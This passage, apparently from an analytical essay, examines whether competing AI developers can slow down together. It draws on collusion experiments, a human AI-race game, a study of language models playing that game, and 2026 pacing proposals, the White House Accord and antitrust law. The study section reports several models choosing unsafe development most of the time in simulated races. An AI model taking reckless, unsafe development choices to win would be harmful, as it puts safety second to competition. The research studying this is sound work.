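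AI combines features of both experiments. A company would lose everything in a catastrophe whether it had one rival or nine, but each additional rival lowers its chance of winning the market. The effect of the number of rivals would therefore depend on whether companies think more about surviving or about winning.

Better ways to punish cheating also help larger groups cooperate. In the markets described above, a seller can punish a cheat only by producing more, which hurts every other seller too. In *Collusion among Many Firms* (2015), Catherine Roux and Christian Thöni let sellers penalize a specific rival. Groups of more than two colluded less than pairs without these penalties, as usual, but with the penalties they colluded much more than they had without them. This supports Axelrod and Keohane's view that large groups struggle partly because they cannot punish a cheat without harming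 members that kept their word.

### What talking changes

In theory, talk between sellers should make little difference. Courts won't enforce an illegal price agreement, so a seller gains as much by breaking one as by undercutting its rivals without having promised anything. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) tested this with groups of two, four, six and eight participants, who set prices as sellers. The seller with the lowest price got all the customers, and only some groups could exchange messages.

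Talking raised profits in groups of every size. Medium-sized groups gained the most, presumably because pairs could already coordinate fairly well without talking and the largest groups struggled to agree even when they could talk. Groups that had talked kept colluding after the experimenters turned off messaging.

A later experiment, *Why factors facilitating collusion may not predict cartel occurrence*, compared groups of two, four and six sellers that chose quantities instead of prices. Pairs colluded more easily than larger groups when sellers could not communicate, but the number of sellers had no significant effect once they could exchange written messages. Going from six competitors to two may therefore matter a lot when they cannot talk, but communication could remove most of that effect.

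The kind of communication also matters. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* compared unrestricted written messages with public announcements of a price that the seller was not obliged to charge. Announcements helped sellers agree on a high price only when there were two sellers and they were alike. With more than two, collusion without written messages remained rare. A chief executive's public call for everyone to slow down is closer to an announcement than to a negotiation.

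These volunteers had several advantages over AI companies. After each round they usually learned what the others had done, while a company cannot see what a rival is training. They also played under fixed rules, and a seller that lost one round could recover in the next. But the volunteers had no catastrophe to fear, and that fear gives real developers a reason to hold back.

### People racing in pairs

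An experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, comes closer to an AI race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Each participant played a technology company racing against one other participant. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more.

The rules were as follows:

1. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5.
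2. Each player earned 1 unit if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.
3. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.
4. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. Players who were level shared it.
5. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk.

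The table gives the expected units per player in a nine-round race under these rules. The last column gives the share of participants' actual choices that were unsafe from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe once, against a safe rival | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

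A player who makes a single unsafe choice against a careful rival can win the whole prize instead of sharing it, which makes the race very close to winner-takes-all. At the highest risk, two players who were always unsafe could expect to lose almost everything, yet participants chose unsafe development more than half the time.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its members were somewhat more reckless than the others.

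The remaining findings come from analyses the researchers chose after seeing these results. People tended to copy their rivals. When a participant had just made a safe choice, the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had been unsafe. The figure fell to about 1.3 in an analysis that accounted for how reckless each pair was in general, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

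The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safely, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). In the same estimates, after a round in which both chose unsafely, the player who was behind was slightly less likely to make an unsafe choice.

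The experiment had no groups of three competitors and no single developer, so it did not directly test whether the number of competitors matters. It also left out the shared danger, since a reckless winner harmed only itself. The results do suggest that a rival's carelessness influences people more than a warning about risk does. But someone playing for £2 may gamble for fun, while a company's board has lawyers, shareholders and months to think. Larger stakes could make developers more careful or more willing to take risks to win.

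Experts have also simulated AI races in games with more realistic rules but less experimental control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game about governments and AI companies. The facilitators saw teams make international agreements, then struggle to keep them. The facilitators did not vary the number of teams to measure its effect.

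### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game and added races with three, four and five companies. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote both studies, so the two are not independent.

In races between two copies of the same model, the models differed far more from one another than the human groups did. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 17 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 percent, and three Gemini models between 73 and 83 percent. Humans averaged 56 percent. Individual people varied widely, while most models each behaved within a narrow range.

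Only two small OpenAI models took part in the 180 larger races, which involved 6,120 decisions. The table shows their unsafe choices. The figures for two companies come from a separate set of races, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Model | 2 companies | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 14% | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 55% | 84% | 87% | 84% |

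Neither model became steadily more reckless between three and five companies. GPT-5.4-nano's jump from two companies to three resembles the market experiments, but the payoffs changed along with the number of companies. In each round the companies shared 4 units in proportion to their speed, and a careful company paid 1 for its precautions. If all were careful, each earned 1 unit in a race of two and 0.33 in a race of three, but lost 0.2 in a race of five. Winning alone instead of sharing the prize was worth an extra 50 units against one rival and 80 against four. The instructions for larger races were also longer. Pham and colleagues therefore conclude that they cannot isolate the effect of group size.

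The effect of falling behind also varied. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 percent of the time when it was leading or level with the leader, and 33 percent when it was last. When the instructions described its chief executive as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, with unsafe choices 63 percent of the time for leaders and 50 percent for those in last place. That may be because the copies in front had already chosen unsafe development more often. Position made almost no difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

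It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers asked another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 685 questions about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how the race stood after a move only 22 percent of the time and calculated an expected payoff correctly 17 percent of the time. Changing the description of the chief executive from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

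So these races mainly show how particular models respond to particular instructions. They could help predict how an AI agent would behave if a company let it make such decisions. They are poor evidence about the people who run AI companies, because those people have careers and reputations to lose, and the models were given their attitude to risk in a prompt.

### Five American developers in 2026

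OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI form a group of five. In market experiments, competitors in groups of that size show little restraint when they cannot communicate, but sometimes a good deal when they can. The actual group is larger because Chinese developers also compete with these companies.

Restraint here means going slower than a company would if it considered only its own models and customers. A company that stops a training run to repair a fault, or delays a model because it failed a safety test, might have done the same without any rivals. These pauses can make the world safer, but they are not evidence that competitors can hold back together.

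#### Calls to slow down

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for pacing AI development in September 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which does not list the head of Meta among the supporters. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

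The Indian news agency ANI reported that Amodei proposed three steps: developers would let independent evaluators work inside their companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

The one step that companies took alone does not require them to slow down, while the steps that would slow them down depend on what others do. Developers would behave this way if they sincerely wanted to slow down together but did not trust one another, or if each wanted credit for supporting a slowdown that it expected never to happen. Evaluators could help to show which explanation is right, because companies that can check one another's hidden progress have less reason to delay an agreement.

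Some critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow, warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. The market experiments give this worry some support. A limit that stops every company from advancing also keeps the leaders ahead, and the members of a successful cartel earn more than they would by competing. A company could therefore favour pacing for both good and bad reasons. Its motives would matter less if the limit applied only to dangerous capabilities and left companies free to compete on price and service.

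#### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats;
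- an internal team that checks that these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

All five developers signed within weeks of the first calls for pacing, so a small group can agree quickly when the terms do little to slow its members. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, and does not cover how fast companies may develop AI. According to the accord, turning its steps into law "may make sense" later, but Gan points out that a law with the same content would still let each company choose its own speed.

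The companies do not have to publish their audit results, and Gan does not model how well the audits would work. Gan expects that the accord will not slow the race, but this also assumes that companies never discuss their pace. The signatories have committed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the experiments suggest that regular conversation can change how a group of five behaves even when nobody can enforce a promise. If the accord ever affects the pace of the race, it is more likely to do so through these meetings than through the audits.

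#### The antitrust obstacle

Competition law limits what the companies may say to one another in those meetings. American law treats an agreement between competitors to fix prices or restrict output as illegal in itself. Courts judge many other joint activities under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. The law firm Crowell & Moring, which Gan cites, thinks the accord's meetings may raise antitrust concerns even though its commitments are about safety.

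An agreement on speed would be legally riskier, since authorities have acted against companies for jointly holding back technology. In 1969 the American government settled a case in which it had accused carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Both cases concerned delays to technology that would have protected the public. AI developers could argue that slowing down together protects the public, but they would have to make that argument after a regulator or a rival had taken them to court.

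Companies have lawful ways around the problem. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts can judge joint research ventures and standard-setting bodies by the rule of reason, and those that notify the government face lower damages. Gan thinks authorities could distinguish a standard for the pace of research from an agreement on prices, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. American companies are also allowed to lobby together for a law that limits them all. Such a law would not be an agreement between competitors, and it would bind even companies that refused to cooperate.

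The law thus makes communication, the method that works best in the laboratory, the hardest one for companies to use. Five companies that may not discuss their speed are in much the same position as the laboratory groups of four and five that could not communicate and never colluded. Mergers that left only two companies would make it easier for them to hold back without talking, but a government might achieve as much by allowing all five to discuss safety limits.

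#### What companies released afterwards

The calls for pacing did not stop new models from appearing, among them Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2.

These releases are weak evidence of what the companies are doing now, because much of the work on a model happens months before its release. A company might also release a finished model while slowing work on the next one. To tell whether any developer has slowed down because its rivals agreed to do the same, outsiders would need to know how much computing power each developer uses for training and how capable its unreleased models are.
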